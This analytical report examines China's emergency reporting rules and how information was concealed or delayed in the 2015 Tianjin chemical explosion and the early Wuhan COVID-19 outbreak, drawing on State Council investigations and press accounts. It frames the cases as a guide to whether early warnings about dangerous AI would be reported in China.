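# Concealed and delayed information in the Tianjin explosion, the Wuhan outbreak and the Zhengzhou floods, and what it predicts about AI warnings in China

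## How news of an emergency is meant to travel up the Chinese state

In the Tianjin explosion, the Wuhan outbreak and the Zhengzhou floods, information that could have saved lives, or shown how many people had died, came late or never came. On 12 August 2015 a warehouse full of dangerous chemicals exploded in the port district of Tianjin, in northern China. The official toll was 165 dead and eight missing, and the firm that ran the warehouse had never declared the hazard. In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan, in central China, began to see patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia, later named COVID-19. Officials there held back and filtered reports of the disease. The city's death count, revised in April 2020, is 3,869. On 20 July 2021 extreme rain flooded Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Central government investigators told reporters that 380 people were dead or missing in the city,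 out of 398 across the province (Zhengzhou Daily, *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问*, 2022). They also found that the city's authorities had withheld up to 139 cases, according to an English account from the State Council, China's cabinet. The three disasters raise the question of whether the firms and officials who first saw signs of a dangerous AI system would report them any sooner.

Chinese policy gives some support for comparing AI warnings with reports of other emergencies. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for mass monitoring, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). An early AI warning sign is evidence of danger before serious harm, such as a worrying test result, an unauthorised action in training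 or a near miss. Here too, a few people in one place would notice the sign first and have to decide whether to tell their superiors.

### The route upward

The levels of government below the State Council are, in descending order, provinces, cities, counties (or districts, inside a large city) and townships. Village and urban neighbourhood committees help the township but are not a layer of government. News of an emergency starts near the bottom, and each level should report it to the level above.

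Two sets of rules govern how emergencies are reported up the Chinese state. The State Council's *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例* (2007), which officials often call Order 493, covers accidents at work, except those involving pollution, nuclear facilities or defence research. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), the Emergency Response Law, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and incidents of public disorder. It dates from 2007, and legislators rewrote it in 2024, after all three disasters. The Tianjin explosion fell under both texts. Order 493 does not cover disease outbreaks or floods, so Wuhan and Zhengzhou came under the Emergency Response Law and the special statutes on disease and floods.

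If a tank explodes at a factory, workers at the scene must tell the head of the firm at once. The head then has one hour to tell the county's work-safety regulator and any other department that oversees the industry. In urgent cases, the workers may call the county themselves. The county regulator reports to the city, the city to the province, and the province to the ministry in Beijing, which since 2018 has been the Ministry of Emergency Management. The report gives the time and place, a short account of what happened, the known and likely numbers of dead, injured and missing, a first estimate of the economic loss, and the steps the firm has taken. If the accident is serious enough, the ministry and the provincial government must each tell the State Council immediately.

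The Emergency Response Law requires counties to appoint full-time or part-time "information reporters" in village and neighbourhood committees. Anyone who notices signs that an emergency may be coming must report them to the local government, the responsible department or a designated expert body, which must check the report. The county government must then report to the government above it "immediately", though the law sets no limit in hours. For infectious diseases, hospitals also have the direct reporting system, an online network built after the 2003 SARS epidemic to send cases straight to the national disease control centre.

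Both texts also let local authorities report past the level directly above them "when necessary". Neither defines when that is, so officials must decide for themselves whether to bypass their own superiors.

### Territorial management and double subordination

Under the principle of territorial management, the local government where an emergency happens leads the response and reports upward. The Emergency Response Law sets out this principle, and the CPC Central Committee and State Council's 2025 emergency plan, *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, repeats it in the same words. The principle is practical because the county is the nearest government and most disasters are local, as the political scientist Lauri Paltemaa told a US congressional commission in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024). If the county cannot contain the danger, it must tell the government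 above, which takes over. The State Council leads the response to the gravest emergencies, and Paltemaa adds that there is always a more powerful Communist Party group behind its command body. He describes the choice of which level leads as essentially political, made by Party leaders.

Under this arrangement, the county or city that has to report an emergency is also the one that should have prevented it, runs the rescue and will take much of the blame. In the first hours, it is often its superiors' only source of information.

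A second line of command ought to correct for this. Every local bureau answers to two superiors. A city's health commission answers to the city government, which pays its staff and whose Party committee picks its head, and to the provincial health commission, which gives it professional direction. Chinese officials call the vertical lines of the ministries *tiao* (strips) and the horizontal lines of territorial government *kuai* (blocks). The reporting rules use both. A county safety regulator reporting an accident to the city regulator must also inform the county government at the same time, and the Emergency Response Law likewise has departments share news with colleagues at their own level while they report to the department above.

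Formally, a local bureau must report bad news to higher authorities even if the mayor wants to withhold it. In practice, the bureau's head owes his job to the local leadership. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, writes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better* (2026) that before the reforms that followed COVID-19, local disease control centres in practice reported to their local health commissions and governments, despite the professional chain to Beijing. George Gao, who headed the national disease control centre, first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from social media on 30 December 2019.

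### Grades and deadlines

The more damage a work accident does, the further up the state it must be reported. Order 493 sorts accidents into four grades by deaths, serious injuries (including acute poisoning) or direct economic loss, and an accident has to meet only one of a grade's three thresholds to fall into it.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss (yuan) | Report must reach | Who investigates |
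|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | under 3 | under 10 | under 10 million | the city | the county |
| Larger | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million | the province | the city |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million | the ministry and the State Council | the province |
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | the ministry and the State Council | the State Council, or a department it authorises |

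The firm has one hour to report an accident, and each level of government then has two hours to pass the report on. News of an accident with ten deaths should therefore reach the ministry within seven hours of the head of the firm hearing of it. In Tianjin the limit is five hours, because the city ranks as a province and has districts directly beneath it.

Zhengzhou had written the same limits into its own rules three years before the flood. Under the Zhengzhou Municipal Government's *郑州市生产安全事故报告和调查处理办法* (2018), a firm has one hour to report to the county, the county has two hours to report to the city, and the city has two hours to report to the province. Times are taken from the first entry in the duty log or the telephone record. These rules covered work accidents, not floods, but the city's officials were very likely familiar with reporting deadlines.

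The reported death toll therefore determines which level of government investigates. A city that reports nine deaths investigates the accident itself, but the province takes over at ten and the State Council at thirty. Order 493 has two safeguards against a low first count. Firms and officials must report corrections to the toll for thirty days after the accident (seven for road accidents and fires), and if a correction in that period raises the accident to a higher grade, the higher government may investigate. A higher government may also investigate whenever it thinks this is necessary. Both safeguards work only if someone at a higher level learns that the first figure was wrong.

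### Four reporting offences

Order 493 forbids any organisation or individual to report an accident late, to omit it, to report it falsely or to conceal it. Officials have a definition of each in the Ministry of Emergency Management's *生产安全事故罚款处罚规定* (2024), a set of rules on fines for firms:

- A late report (迟报) is one made after the time limit. A factory owner hears at noon that a worker has died and calls the county at three.
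- An omission (漏报) leaves out the accident, or a detail such as the place or the number of casualties, through carelessness. A manager counts two dead at the site and forgets the man who died in hospital that evening.
- A false report (谎报) misstates such details on purpose. A mine owner who knows of ten bodies writes down nine.
- Concealment (瞒报) means hiding an accident altogether past the deadline. A builder pays off a dead labourer's family, hoses down the site and files nothing.

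Omission differs from false reporting in being unintentional, and it carries a lower fine. The head of a firm is fined 40 to 60 per cent of a year's income for an omission and 60 to 80 per cent for any of the other three reporting failures. The rates are higher if the failure delayed the rescue, made the accident worse, hindered the investigation or caused a public outcry. Officials face disciplinary action, and prosecution if the act is a crime. Since its 2024 revision, the Emergency Response Law has also barred people from telling others to report late, falsely or not at all, and from obstructing other people's reports.

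These definitions are narrow and written for firms, and people use the words more loosely. The flood investigators accused Zhengzhou of concealing deaths, though the flood itself was public knowledge. Under the ministry's definitions, a firm that hid deaths in an accident it had reported would be guilty of false reporting rather than concealment. From here on, concealment means deliberately hiding information, whether about a whole event or part of its toll.

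Enforcement also has a weak spot. Under Zhengzhou's 2018 rules, when a member of the public or a journalist alleges that someone has concealed an accident, the county government where it happened or the city's own departments check the claim, so the officials investigating a cover-up may be the ones responsible for it.

### Where information can fail

The offences are a lawyer's list. They do not quite match the places where information gets lost, of which there are four:

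1. Nobody records it.
2. Somebody records it but does not pass it up.
3. Superiors receive it but do not believe it or act on it.
4. The state knows, and keeps it from the public.

Failure to record is the hardest failure to detect, because inspectors have no record to alert them. Governments rely on firms to declare what they hold. A site with enough dangerous material counts as a major hazard source, which the operator must register with the authorities, and counties are supposed to keep registers of dangerous sites and inspect them. If the operator doesn't register the site, as in Tianjin, the county's register lacks the entry that should warn officials. Such gaps can be accidental or deliberate.

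The reporting offences were mostly written for cases where information exists but is not passed on. Investigators found that Zhengzhou did not tally and report its casualties daily as the rules required. Yang sees the same problem in Wuhan, where he thinks the information existed but officials failed to send it through the proper channels in time.

Officials can receive news of an emergency and fail to act on it without anyone having broken a reporting rule. Yang writes that by the turn of 2020 the authorities had several genome sequences of the new virus and detailed clinical findings, but still gave too little weight to the possibility that it spread from person to person. The Emergency Response Law treats inaction separately from reporting violations, as a failure to issue a warning or to take the measures a warning calls for, and it punishes the officials responsible only when harm follows.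 Such a failure is also harder to prove than a missed deadline, because an official can say, sometimes correctly, that the evidence was unclear.

The law requires governments to publish information on emergencies promptly, but it also requires local governments to "manage" news coverage of a danger once they have issued a warning. Paltemaa writes that censorship accompanies every large disaster, that the authorities typically hide real casualty figures, and that coverage fades after a while. This is one scholar's generalisation, and the state has also published high tolls, including the 398 for Henan. Still, a government can follow all the reporting rules and notify Beijing within seven hours without telling the people who live near the danger.

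When the State Council proposed rewriting the Emergency Response Law in December 2021, its explanation to legislators, *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明* (2024), acknowledged that the system for reporting and releasing information was not good enough and that this had hurt both speed and accuracy.

### State Council investigations

When an accident reaches the top grade, the State Council sets up an investigation or authorises a department to run one. Under Order 493, the investigation team includes people from the governments concerned, the work-safety regulator, other departments with safety duties, the supervision authorities (who discipline officials), the police and the trade unions. Prosecutors join by invitation, and the team may hire outside experts. No member may have a direct interest in the accident, and the State Council names the leader.

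The investigation team can question anyone and demand any document connected with the accident, and nobody may refuse. The heads of the firm must stay at their posts and answer when called. The team passes evidence of crime to the judicial authorities, and its members may not release anything without the leader's permission. They have 60 days to report, not counting time spent on technical tests, and the State Council can extend this by up to 60 more. The report sets out what happened, the rescue, the deaths and losses, the causes, who was responsible and what punishment each should get, and how to prevent a repeat. Every member signs it. The State Council then has 30 days to approve it, or 60 in special cases.

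Order 493 requires the authorities to publish how they dealt with an accident, except for what the law keeps secret. A 2014 amendment to the Work Safety Law also required the report itself to be published.

The State Council chose to investigate the Zhengzhou flood, although Order 493 did not require it to because a flood is not a work accident. The death toll had jumped from 99 to 302 in three days, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood*, and residents were asking questions. Global Times' *State Council Sets Up Investigation Team to Carry Out Truthful Review* (2021) reports that on 2 August 2021 the State Council formed a team to review the disaster response and punish any dereliction of duty. The State Council approved the team's findings at an executive meeting, and they went online in January 2022. The authorities had counted 302 dead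 and 50 missing in August; the final figure was 398.

State Council investigation reports are the best available evidence of what local officials knew and when, because no journalist or scholar can compel a city to hand over its files. But the investigators work for the State Council and need its approval, so they are in a poor position to judge it or the Party leadership, though they are well able to expose a firm, a county or a mayor. The government has published full reports of this kind on Tianjin and Zhengzhou but none on the first weeks of the Wuhan outbreak, so that account relies far more on scholars, reporters and Wuhan doctors.

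## Tianjin, 2015: hazards the firm never declared

The fullest account of the Tianjin explosion is the State Council's investigation report, *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告*, released in February 2016. The warehouse belonged to Ruihai International Logistics, a private company with 72 staff that handled containers of chemicals passing through the port. Yu Xuewei, the chairman, and Dong Shexuan controlled the company. Yu had spent years in the port's dangerous-goods trade. Dong was the son of a former head of the port police, and he used the connection to smooth the firm's dealings with the officials who licensed and inspected it. Ruihai had opened in November 2012, less than three years before the explosion.

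### Approvals that no other firm received

A company that stores dangerous goods in a Chinese port needs a port operating licence and a certificate for each site where it handles the goods. It can get them only after the site's safety equipment has passed inspection. Ruihai began handling dangerous goods in May 2013 but got both documents on 23 June 2015, seven weeks before the explosion.

For part of that time the firm relied on letters of approval from Tianjin's transport and port bureau, which regulated dangerous goods in the port. Yu wanted the firm to start earning quickly, and he knew that lawful approval involved several departments and would take a long time. He gave money and shopping cards to two officials, Li Zhigang, a deputy head of the bureau, and Feng Gang, who ran port management, and treated them to golf and dinners. Li then issued five letters of a kind the bureau gave no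 other firm. A court later put the bribes at 157,500 yuan, about $23,200, according to Shine's *49 sent to prison for deadly Tianjin blasts*.

These letters did not cover everything Ruihai was doing. In June 2013 it began handling five classes of dangerous goods that the bureau did not approve until July, and the July letter still barred it from storing them. The firm also traded without a licence or an approval from 12 January to 15 April 2014 and from 17 October 2014 to 22 June 2015, 11 months in all.

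The bureau's officials knew that Ruihai had not passed its safety and environmental reviews. They also did not publish the letters or the eventual licence, although the law required it, so a neighbour who searched the official notices would not have learned that the firm had permission to handle flammable and poisonous chemicals.

### One word on the form, another on the plan

The city plan reserved Ruihai's land for modern logistics and ordinary warehouses. In March 2013 the firm began turning it into a yard for dangerous goods without planning permission, a fire review, a safety assessment or a building permit. It applied for the paperwork in mid-August, when the work was nearly finished and the yard had been in use for three months.

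A subsidiary of the state-owned Tianjin Port Group handled the planning application. One of its employees changed "dangerous goods store" (危品库) to "warehouse" (仓库) on the form but left the old label on the attached site plan. Staff at the port group, who made the first check on behalf of the planning bureau, noticed the mismatch and approved the application anyway. The bureau then issued a permit for "Warehouse 1" and "Warehouse 2" with a drawing of "Dangerous Goods Store 1" and "Dangerous Goods Store 2". Its officials never visited the site, which was already operating as a chemical yard.

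The safety assessor, Tianjin Zhongbin Haisheng, wrote both the assessment before construction and the one on completion, which the rules forbid a single firm to do. It deliberately left out the main safety failings and concluded that the site basically complied with the law. *Not all blast neighborhoods listed in safety check* (Tang, 2015) reported that the 161-page assessment became public only after the explosion and listed just one of the nearby residential compounds, 970 metres to the west. The legal minimum distance was 1,000 metres. The Zhengzhou Evening News (2015) used a map to measure the distance to a closer compound, Qingshui Gangwan, at about 560 metres. Its developer, Vanke, said that it bought the land in 2010, when the neighbouring sites were ordinary warehouses, and that it never learned of the change.

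Residents should have had a chance to object during the environmental review. Ruihai submitted false public comments, and the evaluation centre did not check them. Yang Xiaojun, a professor of administrative law, said in Chemistry World's *48 Ruihai Logistics staff and government officials also sentenced* that China needed independent safety evaluators, and that someone would have to oversee them too.

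### What was in the yard

On the night of 12 August 2015, the site held 11,383.79 tonnes of 111 kinds of dangerous goods. These included 680.5 tonnes of sodium cyanide, a deadly poison, 42.5 times the design maximum of about 16 tonnes. The site also held 1,342.8 tonnes of potassium nitrate, 53.7 times its design maximum. An early public estimate, in Scientific American's *Firm in China Chemical Blast Skirted Safety Rules*, had put the potassium nitrate at 500 tonnes.

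Ruihai's traffic, like its stock, was far above the approved level. The firm was approved to handle about 50,000 tonnes a year. Three days after the explosion, the Zhengzhou Evening News reported that figure as its yearly traffic, but in 2015 Ruihai was moving about 60,000 tonnes a month.

The most dangerous item was 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which is stable at ordinary temperatures but can explode in a fire. Port rules ban storing it in the port, so containers of it must go straight on or off the ship. Ruihai kept all of it in its "arrival area" (运抵区), a fenced yard under customs supervision where export containers waited for clearance and loading. The arrival area held 4,840 tonnes of dangerous goods in total.

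Stocks like these made the site a major hazard source, so Ruihai had to report the quantities, the location and the people in charge to the port regulator and the police. It never assessed the danger or registered the site. The port regulator kept no ledger of major hazard sources and did not press the firm to register. The omission mattered on the night of the explosion because the port's fire brigade was part of the port police, who should have received the filing.

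Registration would have put the sodium cyanide on record, but perhaps not the ammonium nitrate, since a firm is unlikely to declare something it cannot legally store. The ammonium nitrate was already in an official file, however. The Tianjin Chemical Design Institute's safety design for the yard showed both chemicals stacked in the open air, and the regulator let the project through. After the explosion, staff at the institute altered the original drawings with their director's consent.

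### Forty-two minutes

The fire started at 22:51:46 in a container of nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material that BBC's *Tianjin chemical blast* (2016) describes as an ingredient of nail polish. Manufacturers keep it damp with alcohol or water because it can ignite by itself when dry. The day's high had been 36°C, and tests showed that the inside of a container can exceed 65°C in such heat. Some of the nitrocellulose dried out, heated up and caught fire.

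The police took a call at 22:52, and the port brigade's fourth squad, based across the road, arrived at 22:56. Its commander found a stack of containers burning fiercely in the arrival area. Other containers blocked the fire lane, so the engines could not get close. He asked Ruihai's staff what was burning, but they did not know. He tried to have a crane clear the lane, but this failed. His crews sprayed the neighbouring stacks to cool them. When the heat grew too strong, he pulled everyone out of the arrival area and continued fighting the fire from outside.

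City fire crews joined them from 23:08 and laid foam as well as water. By then the two services had sent 36 engines and 200 people. They also evacuated more than 100 workers and residents. The first explosion came at 23:34:06, with the force of about 15 tonnes of TNT. The second came 31 seconds later, with the force of about 430 tonnes. It left a crater 97 metres across and destroyed the buildings within 150 metres.

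The staff's answer was probably honest. Investigators concluded that Ruihai's managers knew no more than its loaders about the kinds, amounts and properties of the goods in the arrival area. A week after the disaster, the Zhengzhou Evening News (2015) quoted an executive who remembered about ten 20-tonne containers of ammonium nitrate, or roughly 200 tonnes, a quarter of the official figure. Ruihai had hidden its business from the authorities and had never kept proper records for its own use.

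How many deaths the missing information caused is a matter of judgement. Greenpeace's *China releases Tianjin report, but questions are left unanswered* (2016) suggests that the water used on the fire may have set off the explosions, and that a simple data sheet on the chemicals could have saved dozens of firefighters. The investigators instead attributed the explosions to heat, since burning nitrocellulose passes 1,000°C after half an hour, far above the temperature at which ammonium nitrate decomposes violently. They did accept that some early measures were badly aimed because responders did not know what was stored there. Greenpeace's claim about the data sheet is more convincing, because a commander who knew that 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate stood close to the flames would have had a strong reason to pull his crews much further back.

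Of the 165 dead, 75 were port firefighters, 24 were public firefighters, 11 were police officers and 55 were workers and residents. Five more port firefighters were among the eight missing, so firefighters made up 104 of the 173 people dead or missing. Hospitals admitted 798 injured people. By December 2015, investigators had confirmed direct losses of 6.87 billion yuan.

Some of the 55 worked for neighbouring firms. Ruihai had never signed the required safety notices and mutual-protection agreements with its neighbours, and it did not tell them to leave when the fire broke out. The investigators found that this made the casualties worse.

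### What the authorities already had on file

Several offices knew, or had documents stating, that Ruihai was storing dangerous chemicals. The entry for the environmental authorities comes from Wang (2015), a reporter for *Science and Technology Daily*, and the other entries come from the State Council investigation.

| Office | What it knew or had on file | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Port regulator | A safety design with ammonium nitrate and sodium cyanide in the open yard | Let the project pass |
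| Planning bureau | A site plan marked "dangerous goods store" | Issued a permit for two warehouses |
| Port fire brigade | Its own design review, which mentioned a dangerous goods store in the top fire-risk class | Did not check the explosion-proofing; visited several times but never entered the arrival area |
| Local work-safety office | That Ruihai stored hazardous chemicals | Classed it as an ordinary trading firm and did not inspect it |
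| Environmental authorities | A 2014 file with sodium cyanide on the list of goods the site was designed to hold | Cleared the site |
| Customs | An electronic record of goods in the arrival area | Kept accepting the firm's reports of new arrivals while it had no licence |

Investigators worked out what had been in the arrival area mainly from customs data as it stood at 16:00 on the day of the fire, seven hours before the explosions. For the whole site, they also used shipping declarations from the maritime authority, the port's dangerous-goods system, witness statements and manufacturers' records. That night, the state therefore had a nearly complete list of what was stored in the arrival area, but the firefighters outside it had none of this information. The departments had no shared system, and the investigators recommended building a national one.

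The customs data evidently could not supply a figure for ammonium nitrate, since investigators took theirs from police interviews. With the customs list, the commander would have known about the sodium cyanide and the nitrocellulose, but perhaps not about the ammonium nitrate, which did the most to kill his crews. It is also unclear whether anyone could have found the list for him at eleven at night.

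### Collusion and neglect

Collusion explains part of this. The investigators wrote that some officials had conspired with the firm, issued letters in place of licences and suggested ways around the rules. Because the port regulator was also supposed to register the hazard, the bribes affected both the permit and the record. A regulator who has approved an unlawful site has good reason not to request a filing that would describe it.

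The evidence of bribery centres on the port regulator, though. The investigators mostly described neglect by customs, the planners and the work-safety offices, whose officials skipped a site visit or accepted a form that contradicted its own drawing. Some of the neglect came from unclear duties. Control of the port had passed from the central government to the city, but the port's police and firefighters still answered mainly to the Ministry of Transport. The port group carried out some of the government's checks on its own tenants, and an executive of a port company helped to run the local safety inspection station. Nobody was clearly responsible for safety inside the customs fence, where the ammonium nitrate was. Territorial management depends on one local government being in charge, but several bodies shared control of the port.

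Lu, Fu and Xue (2017), in *天津港“8·12”危险品仓库火灾爆炸事故行为原因研究*, put much less weight on the authorities. They used an accident model to trace unsafe acts back to a firm's habits, management system and safety culture, and then to causes outside the firm. They concluded that Ruihai's own organisation was the leading cause and that outside causes had only a weak influence. That is a fair account of the fire, which began with badly packed nitrocellulose and rough handling by untrained workers, but it explains the scale of the disaster less well. Ruihai could hardly have kept 800 tonnes of a banned substance in a busy port, in a yard under customs supervision, unless officials had failed to look or chosen not to.

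### What the city told the public

At 16:30 on 13 August, 17 hours after the explosions, the city held a press conference. Wen Wurui, head of its environmental bureau, said that air and water pollution was below the limits for industrial firms, and that levels of the six standard air pollutants were normal at four monitoring stations. Those six are fine particles, coarser particles, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, ozone and carbon monoxide. They do not include hydrogen cyanide, the obvious worry with sodium cyanide on the site.

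Investigators later confirmed that the six pollutants stayed roughly normal in the main city. But outside the core of the blast zone, they found that pollutants including hydrogen cyanide, hydrogen sulphide and ammonia exceeded emission limits by 50% to 400% at points up to five kilometres away. Air quality there was stable and within the limits only after 25 August. The investigators did not date each reading, so Wen may not have had the high ones when he spoke. They found no deaths or poisonings from the pollution.

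Gao Huaiyou, deputy head of the city's work-safety regulator, said at another press conference that he could not give an accurate list of the chemicals, the Zhengzhou Evening News reported on 15 August. He said that the warehouse was a transit point whose contents kept changing, that the explosion had wrecked the office where the firm kept its ledgers, and that the managers' accounts did not agree. All three reasons were probably true, but they show how far the regulator depended on the firm for its information. A register kept elsewhere would have survived the explosion. Prosecutors ordered Gao's arrest on 10 September.

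The death toll rose as rescuers found and identified bodies. Tang gave 116 dead and 60 missing on 21 August. By 27 August the city had 145 dead and 28 missing, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Tianjin death toll rises to 145 as memorial park planned* (2015). Those 173 people match the final total, so the figures give no sign that officials held deaths back, though they would not show a victim whom nobody had reported missing.

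There is less evidence about censorship. The authorities jailed a dissident over a retweet about the death toll, according to a headline of 19 August 2015 on the website of the Independent Chinese PEN Center, a writers' group. This was presumably a short police detention, since the explosion had happened only a week earlier. The investigators wrote nothing about deleted posts or restrictions on reporters, but they listed "guiding public opinion" among the tasks of the central government's team in Tianjin.

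They criticized the city's communication only briefly, writing that its release of information had not been timely or effective enough, and that at one stage the city had arranged it badly and handled it wrongly. They recommended, among other things, that emergency plans set clearer requirements for guiding public opinion and for stability maintenance, the duty of officials to prevent alarm, protest and public criticism. The city could meet both requirements without telling residents anything more about the chemicals stored near them.

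### Penalties and trials

The State Council approved the investigation team on 18 August 2015. The team included the Tianjin government and the Ministry of Transport, which had both supervised the port, and its report criticised both. Besides the 49 people already facing criminal proceedings, the team considered 123 others. It recommended disciplinary action against 74, including two deputy mayors and a vice-minister of transport, and warnings or criticism for 48. The remaining person had died during the inquiry. The team did not recommend action against Huang Xingguo, who was mayor, acting Party secretary and head of the city's rescue command. It instead recommended publicly criticising the city's Party committee and government and requiring them to submit a self-criticism to the central leadership.

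Ruihai was to lose its licences, and its heads could never again run a firm in the industry. Zhongbin Haisheng was to lose its top-grade assessor's licence and pay a fine of five times what it had earned from the project.

WGBH's *China jails 49 over deadly Tianjin warehouse explosions* (2016) reported that ten courts delivered verdicts over three days in November 2016, convicting 24 company staff and 25 officials. Yu received a fine of 700,000 yuan and a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which courts usually convert to life imprisonment. China Daily (2016) listed his crimes as illegal storage of hazardous materials, illegal business operations, causing incidents involving hazardous materials, and bribery. Ruihai's deputy chairman, its general manager and three other employees got between 15 years and life, and seven more staff got three to ten years. Eleven people from Zhongbin Haisheng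 also went to prison. The officials got three to seven years for dereliction of duty, abuse of power and taking bribes. The most prominent of them was Wu Dai, head of the city's transport commission.

Yu told the court that he regretted his actions and would not appeal, according to DW's *Nearly 50 convicted for Tianjin disaster* (2016). A victim surnamed Ma said in Radio Free Asia's *China, Rocked by Fresh Blasts, Jails 49 Over Tianjin Disaster* that the fine should have been five million yuan.

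The crimes that China Daily listed for Yu include none of the four reporting offences in Order 493. Those offences concern accidents that have already happened, and nobody could have hidden this one. Ruihai withheld information before the explosion, when it failed to register the site as a major hazard source, which breached the separate rules on dangerous chemicals and ports.

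## Wuhan, 2019 and 2020: reports held back and filtered

While Ruihai kept its chemicals off the official register in Tianjin, doctors in Wuhan spotted the new disease and told their superiors before the end of December 2019. The direct reporting system could have carried the news to Beijing within hours, but city officials did not use it. For the next three weeks, officials in Wuhan and then in Beijing told the public less than they knew.

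### A network built to bypass local officials

During the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, local leaders were slow to pass on bad news, which delayed the government's response. The reporting system that opened in 2004 bypassed local leaders by letting disease control officers in Beijing see a hospital's entry at once, Steven Lee Myers wrote in a New York Times investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald in March 2020. By the end of 2011 the system reached every disease control centre in the country, 98 per cent of medical institutions at county level or above and 88 per cent of township health centres, according to *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (2021) by the Wuhan social scientist Liu Cong.

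A new disease is not on any list of known infections, so doctors could file it as "pneumonia of unknown cause". According to the China specialist Michael Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, a hospital must have a group of experts examine such a case within twelve hours and enter it in the network immediately if they cannot settle the diagnosis. Liu adds that more than five such cases in one area automatically start a check, and that the national disease control centre then sends its own staff.

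The network had worked before. Hospitals used it to report bird flu in 2013, and in November 2019 the national centre warned the public of pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases.

Officials had also practised for an outbreak much like Wuhan's. In July 2019 more than 8,200 of them took part in an online exercise that the national centre described as the biggest of its kind since SARS. In the scenario, a traveller arrived from abroad with a fever. Yang writes that the imagined disease was a novel coronavirus, and that the officials rehearsed reporting, testing, tracing and public communication. Hubei province had run its own exercises around an imported case of MERS, another coronavirus disease, before its capital, Wuhan, hosted the World Military Games that autumn.

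But the network could bypass local officials only if a hospital entered a case, and hospitals answer to local Party and health authorities. Myers found that over the years many hospitals had come to consult those authorities before reporting a troublesome infection, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. CNN's *The Wuhan files* (2020), based on 117 pages of leaked documents from Hubei's disease control centre, reports that staff found the network slow to log into and that the centre's staffing budget was 29 per cent short of its target. Flu cases in Hubei in the week of 2 December 2019 were also about 20 times the number a year earlier, which must have made an unfamiliar pneumonia harder to pick out.

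### The last days of December

On 16 December Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient with a high fever that no medicine brought down. Other hospitals were admitting similar patients. Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at another hospital in the city, reported three of them on 27 December. Her hospital told the district disease control centre, and the city's centre arranged to interview and test the patients the same day. Two days later the hospital reported four more, all from the Huanan seafood market. These dates come from the findings of the National Supervisory Commission, China's anti-corruption agency, which investigated the treatment of Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police reprimanded for warning his friends (Xinhua, 2020).

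Doctors had also sent samples to commercial laboratories. By 27 December one of them, Vision Medicals, had pieced together most of the genome of a new coronavirus that closely resembled SARS. The Associated Press reporter Dake Kang and his colleagues confirmed in *China Confronts COVID-19* (2020) that the company shared the data with Wuhan officials and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences in Beijing.

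By 30 December local disease control offices had counted 25 cases, according to an internal report that Myers cites. That was about five times the number that should have triggered an automatic check, but the check depended on entries in the network, and nobody had made any. Instead, the news went up the old route, from hospital to district to city and province. Yang told Peaple (2024), in *Dali Yang*, that he found this "truly shocking". He told Myers that the local health administration had clearly chosen not to use the network and was trying to deal with the problem inside the province.

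On 30 December, at 15:10 and 18:50, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices asking them to report cases and search for more linked to the market. Swaine notes that the commission had also cautioned staff against releasing information without permission. Somebody posted the first notice online 12 minutes after it went out, and the second appeared at about 19:00. These leaks alerted George Gao, the head of the national centre. By one account, he then asked the head of Wuhan's centre why it had filed nothing in the network for so many days. The first team of experts from Beijing arrived on the morning of 31 December.

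Two doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital also sent out warnings that day. Ai saw a SARS coronavirus listed in a patient's laboratory results, circled the word in red and sent a picture to colleagues. At 17:43 Li, an eye doctor there, told a WeChat group of his old medical school classmates that seven people from the market had SARS. He attached a laboratory result marked positive for the SARS coronavirus and an 11-second video of a lung scan. An hour later he added that it was a coronavirus and that laboratories were still working out which type. He asked his classmates to tell their families to take care but not to spread the news, but someone copied the messages and they spread.

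Managers at the hospital questioned Li the next morning and later had him write a statement about what he had done. Ai told a Chinese magazine that the hospital's disciplinary officials gave her an unprecedented and very severe reprimand. Liu, who cites the interview, writes that the Party secretary called Ai a culprit who was undermining Wuhan's development.

At 13:38 on 31 December the city's health commission announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia. It said investigators had so far found no obvious spread between people and no infected medical staff. Officials in Beijing later said they had ordered Wuhan to make this announcement. At a meeting the same day, officials in Wuhan decided to close the seafood market. Yang describes this decision as based on substantial clinical, genetic and case evidence.

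### 3 January

Hospitals entered some of the first cases in the network on 3 January, too late for an early warning. The same day, Wuhan's health commission began to apply a narrow case definition, which counted patients only if they had been to the market or had been in close contact with another patient who had. Swaine reports that staff were to pass on these criteria by telephone, face to face or in WeChat voice messages, all of which leave little written trace. Experts at the hospital, district, city and province levels each had to review a suspected case before anyone could report it as confirmed. An official from a district disease control centre told the doctor who handled reports at Wuhan Central Hospital that this was a special disease, to be reported only after superiors had given notice.

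The definition excluded people doctors already knew about. Yang points out that the first three patients Zhang Jixian reported were members of one family, and none had been to the market. He traces the definition partly to some leading experts' fear that, during flu season, a broader one would leave them with too many people to test.

Also on 3 January, the National Health Commission, the ministry that oversees the national disease control centre, sent laboratories a confidential notice. It ordered them to destroy their samples of the virus or hand them to designated institutes, and not to publish anything about the virus without government approval. Officials said the order was for laboratory safety, and Chinese law does require approval for experiments on dangerous new viruses. Kang's team reported that some scientists gave another reason, that researchers at the national centre wanted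 to publish first.

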